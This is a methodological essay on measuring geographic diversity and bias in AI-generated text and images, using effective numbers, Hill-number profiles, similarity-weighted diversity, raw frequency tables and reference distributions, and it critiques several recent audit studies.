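Ranking ten models is easier with one figure for each than with two. The obvious candidate is the effective number of places, the number of equally frequent places that would give the same diversity value. Model B has an entropy of 1.783, and a model that named *D* countries equally often would have an entropy of ln *D*. Setting ln *D* = 1.783 gives *D* = exp(1.783) = 5.9, so B's twenty countries are about as varied as six equally frequent ones. Model A scores exactly 5 because its five countries have equal shares.

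### Entropy is not a number of places

Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) that ecologists had confused diversity with the indices they used to measure it. In almost any biological context, a community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight, but its entropy is only a third higher (4.0 against 3.0, using base-2 logarithms). Jost compares entropy to the radius of a sphere, which is a good index of the sphere's volume, but an engineer who used it as the volume would get dangerously wrong answers.

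The same conversion works for other indices: *D* is the number of equally common places that would give the same index value as the real table. The Simpson concentration, for example, is the probability that two mentions drawn at random with replacement are of the same place. For model B it is 0.62² + 19 × 0.02² = 0.392. For *D* equally common countries it would be 1/*D*, so *D* = 1/0.392 = 2.6.

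Skipping the conversion to effective numbers can badly distort comparisons. Ecologists often divided the average index value of several communities by the value for all of them pooled, and read the result as the share of total diversity found in a typical community. Jost did this for butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest, using an index based on the Simpson concentration. The result was 95%, which suggests two nearly identical communities. After conversion it was 59%, not far above the 50% that two completely different communities would give. The two communities were very different, since the average species was more than 30 times as common at its preferred level as at the other.

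Effective numbers are useful for comparing models A and C, which get the same score on every measure so far but have no country in common. Pooling their 200 mentions gives ten countries with equal shares, so the pooled entropy is ln 10 = 2.303 and the effective number is 10. Each model's entropy divided by the pooled entropy is 1.609/2.303 = 0.70, which suggests considerable overlap. The same ratio for effective numbers is 5/10 = 0.50, the lowest possible value for two equally weighted models, which correctly indicates no overlap. If A and C had named the same five countries equally often, the pooled effective number would have stayed at 5 and the ratio would have been 1.

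A common unit would also help readers of AI research. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found more than 40 diversity measures under more than 60 names in 167 papers.

### A family of effective numbers

Model B now has two effective numbers, 5.9 from the entropy and 2.6 from the Simpson concentration. Neither is a mistake. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, showed that both belong to a continuous family, together with the plain distinct count, and that the members differ only in how far they include or ignore rarer species. The formula for these Hill numbers is

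*D*(*q*) = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

where *q* is called the order. At order 0, every place in the table contributes *p*ᵢ⁰ = 1, so the result is the distinct count. Order 2 gives 1/Σ *p*ᵢ², the converted Simpson concentration. At order 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as *q* approaches 1 the formula approaches exp(*H*).

The meaning of *q* is easier to see if the Hill numbers are written as averages, which is how Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), explain them. Call 1/*p* the rarity of a place. In model B, the United States has a rarity of 1/0.62 = 1.61 and each of the other countries has a rarity of 50. The Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 are three averages of these rarities, weighted by the countries' shares:

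- order 0, the ordinary average: 0.62 × 1.61 + 0.38 × 50 = 20
- order 1, the geometric average: 1.61^0.62 × 50^0.38 = 5.9
- order 2, the harmonic average: 1/(0.62/1.61 + 0.38/50) = 2.6

Large values strongly raise the ordinary average, so the rare countries dominate the result at order 0. They matter less in the geometric average and hardly at all in the harmonic one. As *q* keeps growing, the Hill number approaches 1 divided by the largest share, and the other countries no longer affect it.

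The table gives Hill numbers for the four combinations of breadth and evenness, again with 100 country mentions each.

| | Order 0 | Order 0.5 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty countries, 5 times each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model B | 20 | 12.1 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| United States 96 times, four others once | 5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

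B is four times as diverse as A at order 0 and about half as diverse at order 2. A diversity profile plots the Hill number against the order *q*. A's profile is flat at 5, while B's falls steeply from 20 and crosses A's at *q* = 1.13. B is therefore more diverse at order 1 (5.9 to 5.0), but a slightly higher order would reverse the ranking.

Leinster and Cobbold recommend publishing the whole profile. This is most useful when two models' curves cross, because someone then has to decide which order suits the question. If one model's curve lies above another's at every order, as the evenly spread model's lies above A's, one number is enough because every order gives the same ranking.

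Jost argues for order 1 because only that order weighs each species exactly by its frequency, while lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. Order 1 is therefore a sensible default, but the right measure depends on what the auditor is worried about. If the complaint is that a model never mentions most of the world, the distinct count is the relevant figure. If the complaint is that one country dominates the answers, order 2 is more relevant, and by that measure B is clearly worse than A.

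Order 2 also needs the least data. In a sample of 25 mentions from model B, the distinct count averages 8.5 instead of 20. The order-1 number is about 4.1 instead of 5.9, and the order-2 number is about 2.4 instead of 2.6.

### What a single number gains and loses

The order-1 number follows directly from the distinct count *S* and the normalised entropy *J*. Since *H* = *J* × ln *S*,

exp(*H*) = *S*^*J*

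For model B, the effective number of places is 20^0.595 = 5.9. The effective number equals the distinct count when *J* is 1 and falls towards 1 as *J* falls towards 0.

The main advantage of an effective number is that it is easy to understand. "Equivalent to six equally frequent countries" needs much less explanation than "a normalised entropy of 0.60". Ratios between effective numbers are also meaningful, so we can say that B is 19% more diverse than A at order 1.

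Hill numbers also have what Jost calls the doubling property. Suppose an auditor splits each of B's countries into a northern and a southern half, each with half of the country's mentions. The effective number doubles from 5.9 to 11.9, as it should when there are twice as many places in the same proportions. *J* rises from 0.60 to 0.67, although the mentions are no more equal than before.

*GeoDiv*, the audit of generated images, turns the effective number into a score from 0 to 1 by calculating (exp(*H*) − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options. This looks like *H*/ln *K* but behaves very differently:

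| Effective number, out of 193 countries | *H*/ln 193 | (exp(*H*) − 1)/192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (model A) | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 5.9 (model B) | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 13.9 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 97 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Readers are likely to assume that a score of 0.50 means the model gets about halfway to full diversity. On the logarithmic scale, a model reaches 0.50 with the equivalent of only 14 countries. *GeoDiv*'s scale fits that assumption better, though almost any model asked to name a country will score very low on it.

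A single number can't show why it changed. Suppose a developer releases two updates of model B. The first still names the United States 62 times but names 38 other countries once each. The second names the same twenty countries as before but cuts the United States to 54 mentions and spreads the rest as evenly as possible. Both updates raise the effective number from 5.9 to 7.7, although the first only adds countries and the second weakens the default to the United States. The distinct count separates them, at 39 for the first and 20 for the second.

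So the effective number can't replace the pair, but it can replace *J* within it. "20 countries, equivalent to 5.9" contains the same information as "20 countries, with a *J* of 0.60", since *J* = ln 5.9/ln 20, but it gives both figures in countries. This fits Jost's later argument in *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* that richness, unlike diversity, can be split into independent parts, the effective number and a factor for inequality. For model B, 20 = 5.9 × 3.4, so the model names 3.4 times as many countries as it would need for the same diversity with equal shares. For model A, the factor is 1.

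### Two applications to language models

*Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* applied Hill numbers to the places named in AI text. The researchers tested two models, now old, from each of three companies: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Mistral's 7B and Large, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They opened many separate sessions and gave each the same short prompt, such as "Describe people in a specific country. Pick one country." They then calculated the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 from the countries or continents that the model named.

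The study found that less advanced models could be more varied, and that changing the concept or geographic scale in the prompt could also raise the diversity of the answers. An effective number therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and a ranking of models from one prompt may not hold for another. Effective numbers also aren't comparable across geographic scales, because five is close to the maximum for continents but very low for countries.

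In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used the order-1 number on a much larger scale, for factual claims instead of places. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. They chose exp(*H*) because the number of different claims doesn't reflect how often each one appears, and because the logarithm makes entropies hard to compare.

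Averaged over the topics, the claims on web pages found through Google had an effective number of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model in the study. The natural logarithms of the two numbers, 8.04 and 7.87, differ by only 2%.

Wright and colleagues made the samples comparable by rarefying them to equal coverage instead of equal size. For each topic, they cut every model's set of claims down to the lowest estimated coverage among the models. The web pages had much lower coverage than the models, and the researchers cut them only when their coverage was above that minimum, so they consider the gap of 18.7% an underestimate. The gap could also be an overestimate, because the grouping program missed some matches between claims. If it missed more of them in the varied prose of web pages than in the more uniform prose of models, it made the web seem more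 diverse than it is.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen. This is compatible with the finding that older models name more varied places, because a newer model can give far more facts about democracy or the Berlin Wall and still answer "Japan" whenever someone asks for a country. Both studies found more diversity in small models than in large ones. Wright and colleagues, who measured the diversity of claims, suggest that large models memorise more and so converge on the same answers.

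### Allowing for similar places

Hill numbers treat France and Belgium as no more alike than France and Fiji. Leinster and Cobbold object to the same assumption in ecology, which makes six species of barnacle count as just as diverse as six dramatically different species. They add a similarity score for each pair of species, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

Their formula uses each species' "ordinariness", which is the average similarity between that species and an individual drawn at random. Writing *z*ᵢⱼ for the similarity between places *i* and *j*, the ordinariness of place *i* is Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ, and the Leinster-Cobbold number is

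(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ)^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*))

If different places have zero similarity, the ordinariness of a place is its share of mentions, and the formula gives the Hill number. At order 2, the result is easy to interpret because it is 1 divided by the average similarity of two mentions drawn at random.

Suppose an auditor gives two countries a similarity of 0.5 if they are on the same continent and 0 if they are not. In model A, the United States shares a continent with Canada, and the United Kingdom with France, so each of these four countries has an ordinariness of 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. Japan stays at 0.20. The average ordinariness is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28, so the effective number is 1/0.28 = 3.6. The table compares A with a model that names twenty European countries equally often, using order 2 throughout.

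| Similarity within a continent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Twenty European countries, 5 times each | 20.0 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

The correction lowers the score of a model that names only European places, as it should. But which model scores higher depends on whether the auditor chooses 0.1 or 0.5, and no fact about geography determines which value is right. Model C gets the same scores as A because its countries are spread across three continents in the same pattern.

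Accounting for similarity also adds a third component to an index that already combines richness and evenness. Chen and Grinfeld (2024), in *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness similarity and richness*, point out that there is no general reason why such an index should split back into these three components, or why there should be only one way to split it.

*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* applied the Leinster-Cobbold number to pictures of Vienna. The researchers gave the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each to five OpenAI image models and to GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompt and passes it to an image model. They recorded the landmark in the foreground of each picture. DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts, so for GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 they also recorded the first landmark in the rewritten text.

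The paper describes similarity as the reciprocal of the number of Wikidata links, but its formula adds 1 to that number first, so the similarities are lower than the description implies. St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche have a similarity of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the cathedral and the State Opera have 1/5 instead of 1/4.

More confusingly, one sentence in the paper's methods section also says that the Hill number is always smaller than the Leinster-Cobbold number, when it is never smaller. A place is completely similar to itself, so its ordinariness is at least as large as its share, and accounting for similarity can only lower the diversity or leave it unchanged. The paper's results show the correct order, with a highest Hill number of 6 and a highest Leinster-Cobbold number below 3.5.

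The researchers take this drop as evidence that the models are considerably less diverse than the Hill number suggests, but much of it comes from the similarity scale. Every pair of landmarks in the study has a similarity of at least 0.20, even the cathedral and the Danube. A model that showed all ten landmarks equally often would therefore have an order-2 Leinster-Cobbold number of only about 3.4. We could learn much about the models from a low score only if the scale gave unrelated landmarks a value near 0.

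The study also reports that the models' ranking changes when similarity is included. DALL·E 2, the oldest, had the highest Hill number at orders above about 1, while GPT Image 1.5, the newest, had the highest Leinster-Cobbold number at orders above about 1.5. The published landmark shares suggest another explanation for this change, so it may not be a good argument for including similarity. A third of DALL·E 2's images showed no identifiable landmark. Of the 20 that did, 14 showed the cathedral, which gives an order-2 Hill number of 1.9. The figure for GPT Image 1.5 is 2.4, so it is already ahead without accounting for similarity.

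DALL·E 2, the oldest model, comes first only if "no identifiable landmark" counts as a landmark of its own, which raises its effective number to 2.9. The researchers probably counted it that way. If so, DALL·E 2 scored high for variety partly because it failed to draw a recognisable landmark in some images.

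## What do the raw frequency counts show that both measures hide?

Models A and C both have a distinct count of 5 and a normalised entropy of 1.00, although A names only rich countries and C names none of them. Both measures use only the sizes of the shares, so shuffling the names in either table would not change the scores. About 2.1 billion sets of five countries can be drawn from the 193 UN members, and any of them would score the same as A if each country were named 20 times.

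The Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the Hill numbers also ignore which place has which count. *Entropic Representation and Estimation of Diversity Indices* (2014) lists this property as an axiom for diversity indices, whose values should not change when species swap labels, and notes that most, if not all, popular indices satisfy it. The axiom suits ecology better than an audit of geographic bias.

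Readers can't safely guess from a distinct count or an entropy score which places a model favours. For *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), researchers asked people and six language models to pick a successful country and write about it. Asian countries made up 57% to 100% of the models' choices, depending on the model, and 47% of people's. Only one model, Gemini 1.5, ever chose an African country, while 8% of people did. A reader who saw only a low entropy might have assumed that the models favoured the West, as in most other audits. The same models named proportionally fewer Asians than people did when asked to name ten Olympic swimmers.

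The places a model names can also depend on who is asking. When Chen and colleagues gave models a list of 100 venues, each answer was supposed to contain ten of them, which gives *S* = 10 and *J* = 1.00 for every user. But average spending per transaction was 117% higher at venues recommended to users with incomes above $200,000 than at those recommended to users with incomes below $25,000. Some of this difference is sensible personalisation, but when every prompt in a second run stated the same generous budget, the richest users still got venues that were $13.30 more expensive per transaction.

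### Twelve cultures in one table

In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) studied default cultural choices instead of place names. They put 304 questions about food, family and leisure to six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each question had four answers from different cultures, and the model picked one without seeing the culture labels. For breakfast, the options were eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom).

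Some cultures appeared as options more often than others, so the researchers divided the number of times a model chose each culture by the number of times it was an option. They then rescaled the twelve rates to add up to 1. The resulting figures are not raw counts, but each is still labelled with its culture.

The Gini coefficients ranged from 0.327 for Gemma 3n E4B to 0.397 for DeepSeek. The researchers also report each model's divergence from equal shares, which here equals ln 12 − *H* and ranges from 0.124 to 0.197. Normalised entropy, *H*/ln 12, is therefore between 0.92 and 0.95, which looks close to perfect. The shares, averaged over the six models, look much less even:

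| Culture | Share | Culture | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.182 | Greece | 0.071 |
| United States | 0.170 | West Java | 0.056 |
| China | 0.098 | Algeria | 0.055 |
| South Korea | 0.097 | Assam | 0.047 |
| Spain | 0.091 | Ethiopia | 0.030 |
| Indonesia | 0.074 | Northern Nigeria | 0.030 |

The United Kingdom and the United States together account for about 35% of the selections, twice what they would have if every country had an equal share. The United Kingdom is selected six times as often as Ethiopia. If those two countries swapped shares, the Gini coefficient and the entropy would stay the same.

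The lead may partly reflect how the researchers labelled the answers. People eat toast and eggs for breakfast in many countries, and people in Britain also eat porridge, which the researchers assigned to West Java. If the British and American options tend to be more generic, a model could choose them often without any preference for Britain or America.

Named shares also let readers check a paper's other figures. Arora and colleagues calculate the gap between the average share of four favoured cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and China) and that of three neglected ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). The shares in the table give a gap of 0.101, but the gaps published for the six models average 0.111. The two figures should match, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. Readers could not have found this discrepancy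 from the Gini coefficients, though it is too small to change the conclusion.

### Linking names to other statistics

Once each count is matched to a named place, an auditor can look up other facts about that place. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) did this in a small early test in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*. They asked GPT-3.5 for five different lists of countries, ten times each, and collected 50 answers. The lists were of countries where one could find warm neighbours, intelligent neighbours, hard-working neighbours, people of integrity, or a beautiful and loving spouse.

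Countries where more infants survive tended to be mentioned more often, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between mention counts and infant survival rates. Median infant mortality was 3.15 deaths per 1,000 live births among the countries mentioned and 14 among those never mentioned.

This is weak evidence about language models in general, since it comes from 50 answers by one very old model. Two of the five requests also mentioned raising children, which is a fair reason to favour countries with low infant mortality. The method is still sound, but it only works if the auditor knows each country's count, including the zeros.

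*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) applies a similar test to the captions in large image datasets. The number of captions per country correlated at 0.82 with GDP, which depends on a country's size as well as its wealth. African countries appeared in 3.8% of captions. This suggests that some of the unevenness in models' output may start in the training data, although these were image captions.

The choice of countries for such a test matters a lot. In *Destination (Un)Known*, Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for travel advice on behalf of 216 invented travellers. They compared each country's number of recommendations with its score in the World Economic Forum's tourism index and found weak correlations (0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for DeepSeek) that were not significant. They concluded that such rankings have little influence on the models' recommendations.

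The published p-values imply that the correlations cover only about 22 countries for ChatGPT and 17 for DeepSeek, even though ChatGPT named 45 countries outside the index's top 30. The researchers probably compared only countries near the top of the index, whose scores are similar, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. Including the low-scoring countries could have changed the result.

### The top and bottom of the table

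*S* and *J* don't even determine the sizes of the leading shares. Suppose a model's text mentions the United States 38 times, the United Kingdom 37 times, seven other countries twice each and eleven once each. It has 20 countries and a *J* of 0.60, the same as model B. But B has one default country with 62% of the mentions, while this model has two, with 38% and 37%.

The most frequent place names can also reveal possible mistakes. Andreev and colleagues report that DeepSeek's most frequent country for travellers interested in cultural heritage was Canada, at 64%. For sun and sea it was Japan, followed by Kenya. These are strange choices for those themes and need checking. DeepSeek may have given odd advice, or the theme labels may have been mixed up during processing.

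The table of raw counts shows which places a model never mentions. Two models that each omit 50 of 100 venues both have a distinct count of 50, whether they omit the same venues or entirely different ones. Chen and colleagues had the names, so they could show that models largely omit the same venues. They also found that venues with more Yelp reviews were more likely to appear. The number of reviews was a much stronger predictor than the average rating, with a coefficient about 14 times as large.

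Raw counts also show when some countries replace others, because they record each country by name. When Shailya and colleagues asked for universities that were regionally accessible to the student, Llama's scores for Italy, Japan, Germany, South Africa and the Philippines all fell from above 0.65 to zero. If five other countries replaced these in the recommendations, the distinct count would stay the same. Raw counts would show whether the original five disappeared, but the scores don't, because a country also gets zero when a model recommends only its lowest-ranked university.

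### Mentions per response

Shares describe how a model divides its place mentions, but not how often it names any place. The table compares three invented models that each name model A's five countries 20 times, so all three have *S* = 5 and *J* = 1.00.

| | One country in every response | One country in every tenth response | All five countries in every fifth response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place mentions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
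| Responses | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Responses without a place | 0 | 900 | 80 |
| Mentions per response | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Responses that name Japan | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |

The first two models have identical frequency tables, but a user of the first is ten times as likely to read about Japan. An auditor who keeps collecting answers until there are 100 mentions will miss this difference unless they also record the number of responses. The average rate isn't enough either. The first and third models both average 1.0 mentions per response, but four out of five answers from the third contain no country names.

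The rate of references to locations can vary between places. In answers to about 100,000 travel requests, Bhagat and colleagues found fewer references to locations when the answers were about poorer countries. Shares calculated separately for each country would hide this difference, because they always add up to 1.

Andreev and colleagues report that DeepSeek's four leading countries for sun and sea had frequencies of 53%, 44%, 43% and 42%. These are probably the percentages of travellers who got at least one recommendation for each country. They can't be shares of all mentions, because they add up to 182%.

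### The limits of raw counts

A full country table may need 193 rows, and Llama's university recommendations alone would fill 481. Tables this long are hard to compare by eye, so summary measures are still useful.

Some summaries, such as the Jaccard index, do use the names. The index divides the number of places that appear in both tables by the number that appear in at least one. For models A and C it is 0/10 = 0, which shows that their tables share no places. *Supplementary material for Unequal Opportunities* recommends the index for comparing lists of towns, but the formula it gives has an extra factor of 2, so identical lists would score 2 instead of 1.

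Raw counts also depend on the sample size. Twenty mentions of Japan make up 20% of a sample of 100 but only 0.2% of a sample of 10,000. Zero counts need particular care, because a country with a true share of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 independent mentions.

A table that combines different prompts can mislead as much as a summary measure. Manvi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes, with ten answers for each. It chose Africa in all 30 answers about safaris, wildlife and deserts, but in none of the 50 about meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. Including the 20 answers about meeting diverse or kind people, the totals are 40 for Africa and 60 for Europe. These totals look balanced, with a *J* of 0.97, and hide the strong stereotype that appears in the counts for each purpose.

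Finally, a frequency table shows only the categories that the auditor recorded. In one part of the DiSCo study, the prompt listed a fact about each of the four options. GPT-5.4 Nano picked the option whose fact came first 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. But the researchers rotated the order of the facts, so this bias favoured each of the letters A to D equally, and the normalised entropy of the chosen letters was between 0.92 and 1.00 across the models. A frequency table of letters would have looked as even. The researchers found the bias only because they had also recorded the position of each fact.

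### What to publish

The following items would let readers check an audit and reuse its data:

| Item | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Mentions of every named place, separately for each prompt | Recalculate any measure, regroup the places or compare them with other statistics |
| Number of responses that name each place | See whether a few repetitive responses produced a high count |
| The full list of places that could have appeared | Identify the places never mentioned |
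| Total mentions and total responses | Calculate shares and rates |
| Responses without a place, with refusals listed separately | See how often users get no place |
| Extraction program, gazetteer and matching rules | Repeat the count and judge its errors |

A file with one row per mention, giving the place, the prompt and a response number, covers most of this. It also records which places appear together, which a table of totals does not. Responses that mention no place need their own rows, or the file will omit them.

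Matching rules affect the counts. Andreev and colleagues assigned names of regions to the countries they contain, so a single mention of Scandinavia could add three countries to the table. Chen and colleagues required a restaurant name to be at least 0.9 similar to that of a real venue and set a minimum score for the venue's distance from the centre of the neighbourhood. That minimum works out from the formula to about ten kilometres. All the venues on the list were within five, so the distance condition excluded none of them, and only name similarity decided whether a restaurant counted as real.

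## Which distribution of places would count as unbiased?

Liu and colleagues describe bias as a systematic deviation from a reference distribution, which is the set of shares that an auditor treats as unbiased. Many audits never state one, but any audit that reports normalised entropy implicitly uses equal shares as its reference, because a model can get the top score only by naming every place equally often. With the raw frequency table, readers can compare a model's shares with whatever shares they consider fair.

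### The standard inside normalised entropy

A common measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If place *i* has a share of *p*ᵢ in the model's text and *r*ᵢ in the reference distribution, the divergence is

KL = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

The logarithm is positive for places with more than their reference share and negative for places with less. KL is the average of these logarithms over all the model's mentions. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

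Suppose the reference gives all *K* possible places an equal share, 1/*K*. Then ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) is ln *p*ᵢ + ln *K*. The average of ln *p*ᵢ is −*H*, so

KL = ln *K* − *H*

The maximum entropy minus a model's entropy is therefore the model's KL divergence from equal shares, so normalised entropy, *H*/ln *K*, equals 1 − KL/ln *K*. For model A and 193 countries, the divergence is 5.263 − 1.609 = 3.65.

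For *H*/ln *S*, the reference is equal shares among the places that the model happened to name, so it changes with every model.

Giving each country an equal share of recommendations can be the wrong standard. If three countries have 60%, 30% and 10% of the world's ski resorts, an auditor might decide that recommendations should follow these shares.

| | Shares | Normalised entropy | Divergence from the reference |
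|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Even model | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Reversed model | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The even model has the highest entropy score, although it recommends the third country more than three times as often as it should. The matching and reversed models have the same entropy score but different divergences.

### Omissions and the direction of the comparison

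Swapping the model and reference distributions changes the KL divergence. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the reference first and calls a system "geo-aligned" if, for every question and location, its answers diverge from the locally appropriate answers by less than a set tolerance.

In their example, an American asks whether pharmacies sell pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, over the counter. They assume an appropriate mix of answers would be 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires a prescription" and 5% warnings about doping rules in sport. One system gives the first answer 99.8% of the time and has a divergence of 0.77 from this mix. Another gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and has a divergence of 0.03.

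With the model first, the figures are 0.21 and 0.03. The first system looks much less bad because the average is weighted by the system's own output, so the two answers it almost never gives count for little. An auditor who worries about missing countries should therefore put the reference first.

However, the divergence is then infinite if the model leaves out any country in the reference, as A does with 188 of 193. Auditors avoid this by adding a small constant to every share, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. With equal shares as the reference, adding 0.001 to each of A's shares and rescaling gives a divergence of 1.7, while adding 0.000001 gives 8.2.

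### Ratios for single places

To judge one place, an auditor can divide its share of mentions by its reference share. A ratio above 1 means the place is over-represented, and a ratio below 1 means it is under-represented. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population and 62% of model B's mentions, so its ratio is about 15 if population is the standard.

These ratios are very unstable for small places. Iceland has about 0.005% of the world's population, so a sample of 100 mentions should contain 0.005 mentions of it. The ratio is 0 if the model never names Iceland and about 200 if it names Iceland once. The auditor would need a sample of about 100,000 mentions to expect five of Iceland.

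Grouping small countries together helps, as does reporting the difference in shares next to the ratio. One mention of Iceland in 100 is an excess of 1 percentage point, while the excess for the United States in model B is 58 points. The model-first KL is also less sensitive to small places because it weights each logarithm by the model's share. One mention of Iceland adds 0.01 × ln 200 = 0.05 to the divergence, while the United States adds 1.7 in model B.

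### Equal shares or population

The simplest standard gives every country an equal share of mentions. It needs only a list of countries, and it weights them equally, as the UN General Assembly does in its votes. But it gives Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, as many mentions as India, which has over 1.4 billion. It also depends on borders, since if a country splits in two, the combined share of the two new countries is nearly double the original.

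A population standard gives equal weight to each person rather than each country. India and China alone would then get about 35% of all mentions, and dozens of small countries would almost never appear. Population is also irrelevant to many prompts, such as requests for ski resort recommendations.

Models A and C tie under the first standard but not the second. The table gives their model-first divergence from each standard, calculated with rounded population figures for 2024.

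| Standard | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 193 countries | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Population | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Model C is closer than Model A to the population standard because its five countries have about 28% of the world's people, while A's have about 8%, but both models are far from it.

### LocQA

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?", whose answer depends on a country the question doesn't name. Their test, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages and 2,156 answers for 49 locales, meaning countries where people speak the question's language. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

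The first measure, US bias, covers the 11 languages other than English. It is the proportion of responses that include the American answer, minus the proportion expected by coincidence. The subtraction is needed because some countries share America's answer, as Indonesia does with its drinking age of 21. On average, 50% of responses included the American answer, against an expected 26%, so the average bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

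Much of this bias is hard to interpret. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. One reply to a question in Korean about phone codes listed those of Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan, and it counts towards US bias even though it also mentions Japan. A model that gives longer lists can therefore get a higher score without favouring America over other countries. When models were compared before and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), the rise in US bias correlated at 0.95 with the rise in the number of answers per question. Counting how often models add Japanese or French answers in the same way would show how much of the effect is specifically American.

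Long lists can't explain the 6.5% of responses in which American facts replaced the local ones, such as a reply to a question in French that dated "the constitution" to 1787. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a similar default inside three open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It compared each model's internal state with and without a country in the prompt. When no country was given, the models behaved as if the prompt had named the United States. Across 75 countries, naming the country tended to improve the answers more when it changed the internal state more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

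LocQA's second measure, regional bias, is a representation ratio for countries that share a language. In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Congo and Mali. Each model answered each question once per language, so a single model's ratio for a country is based on at most 44 responses and is less reliable than the average over all the models.

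LocQA takes its reference shares from the test's own answers, with an allowance for answers that several countries share. A model that picked one of a language's countries at random for each question, and gave that country's answer, would on average match the reference share for every country. LocQA's regional standard is therefore equal shares per country.

The choice of standard affects the study's main regional conclusion, that models act as "demographic probability engines" and effectively erase smaller nations. The ratio rises with population, but only by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase. Suppose one country has 100 million speakers and a ratio of 1.10, and another has 10 million speakers and a ratio of 0.91. If their reference shares are equal, they get 55% and 45% of the two countries' combined total. Shares proportional to population would be 91% and 9%, so the smaller country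 gets five times its population share. Mor-Lan and colleagues do note that the pattern dampens differences in population. The smaller country is still under-represented if the standard is equal shares, but over-represented if the standard is population.

### Supply of the thing asked for

When users ask for universities or restaurants, a natural reference is where the universities or restaurants are. In the audit of university advice by Shailya and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom received between 52% and 80% of the recommendations, depending on the model. Three standards give very different ratios for the two countries combined:

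| Standard | Reference share | Over-represented by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 193 countries | 1.0% | 50 to 77 |
| Population | 5.1% | 10 to 16 |
| Universities in the study's catalogue | 19.1% | 2.7 to 4.2 |

Supply is the most lenient of the three baselines and probably the most sensible, since a country with few universities gives a model few to recommend. Even against this baseline, the two countries are heavily over-represented.

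The argument against using supply as the baseline is that it treats existing inequality as fair. Rich countries have more universities partly because they are rich, and a model that copied this distribution would count as unbiased. Supply also depends on the list used. The catalogue contains only ranked universities, and a directory of every institution would probably give the United States and the United Kingdom a different share. Finally, a student needs universities that offer the right course in a language they speak, at a price they can pay, rather than a representative sample of the world's universities.

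### Tourism rankings and relevance to the user

The travel audit by Andreev and colleagues shows how hard it is to set a standard for personal advice. They invented 216 travellers who differed in country of origin, age, gender and interests. For each traveller, they sent three prompts to both ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each asking for five destinations, for a maximum of 6,480 recommendations (216 × 2 × 3 × 5).

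The researchers checked whether cities were in Euromonitor's top 100 and countries in the World Economic Forum's top 30 for tourism, and treated a high share of listed places as popularity bias.

| | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities outside the top 100 | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| Countries outside the top 30 | 30.5% | 34.8% |
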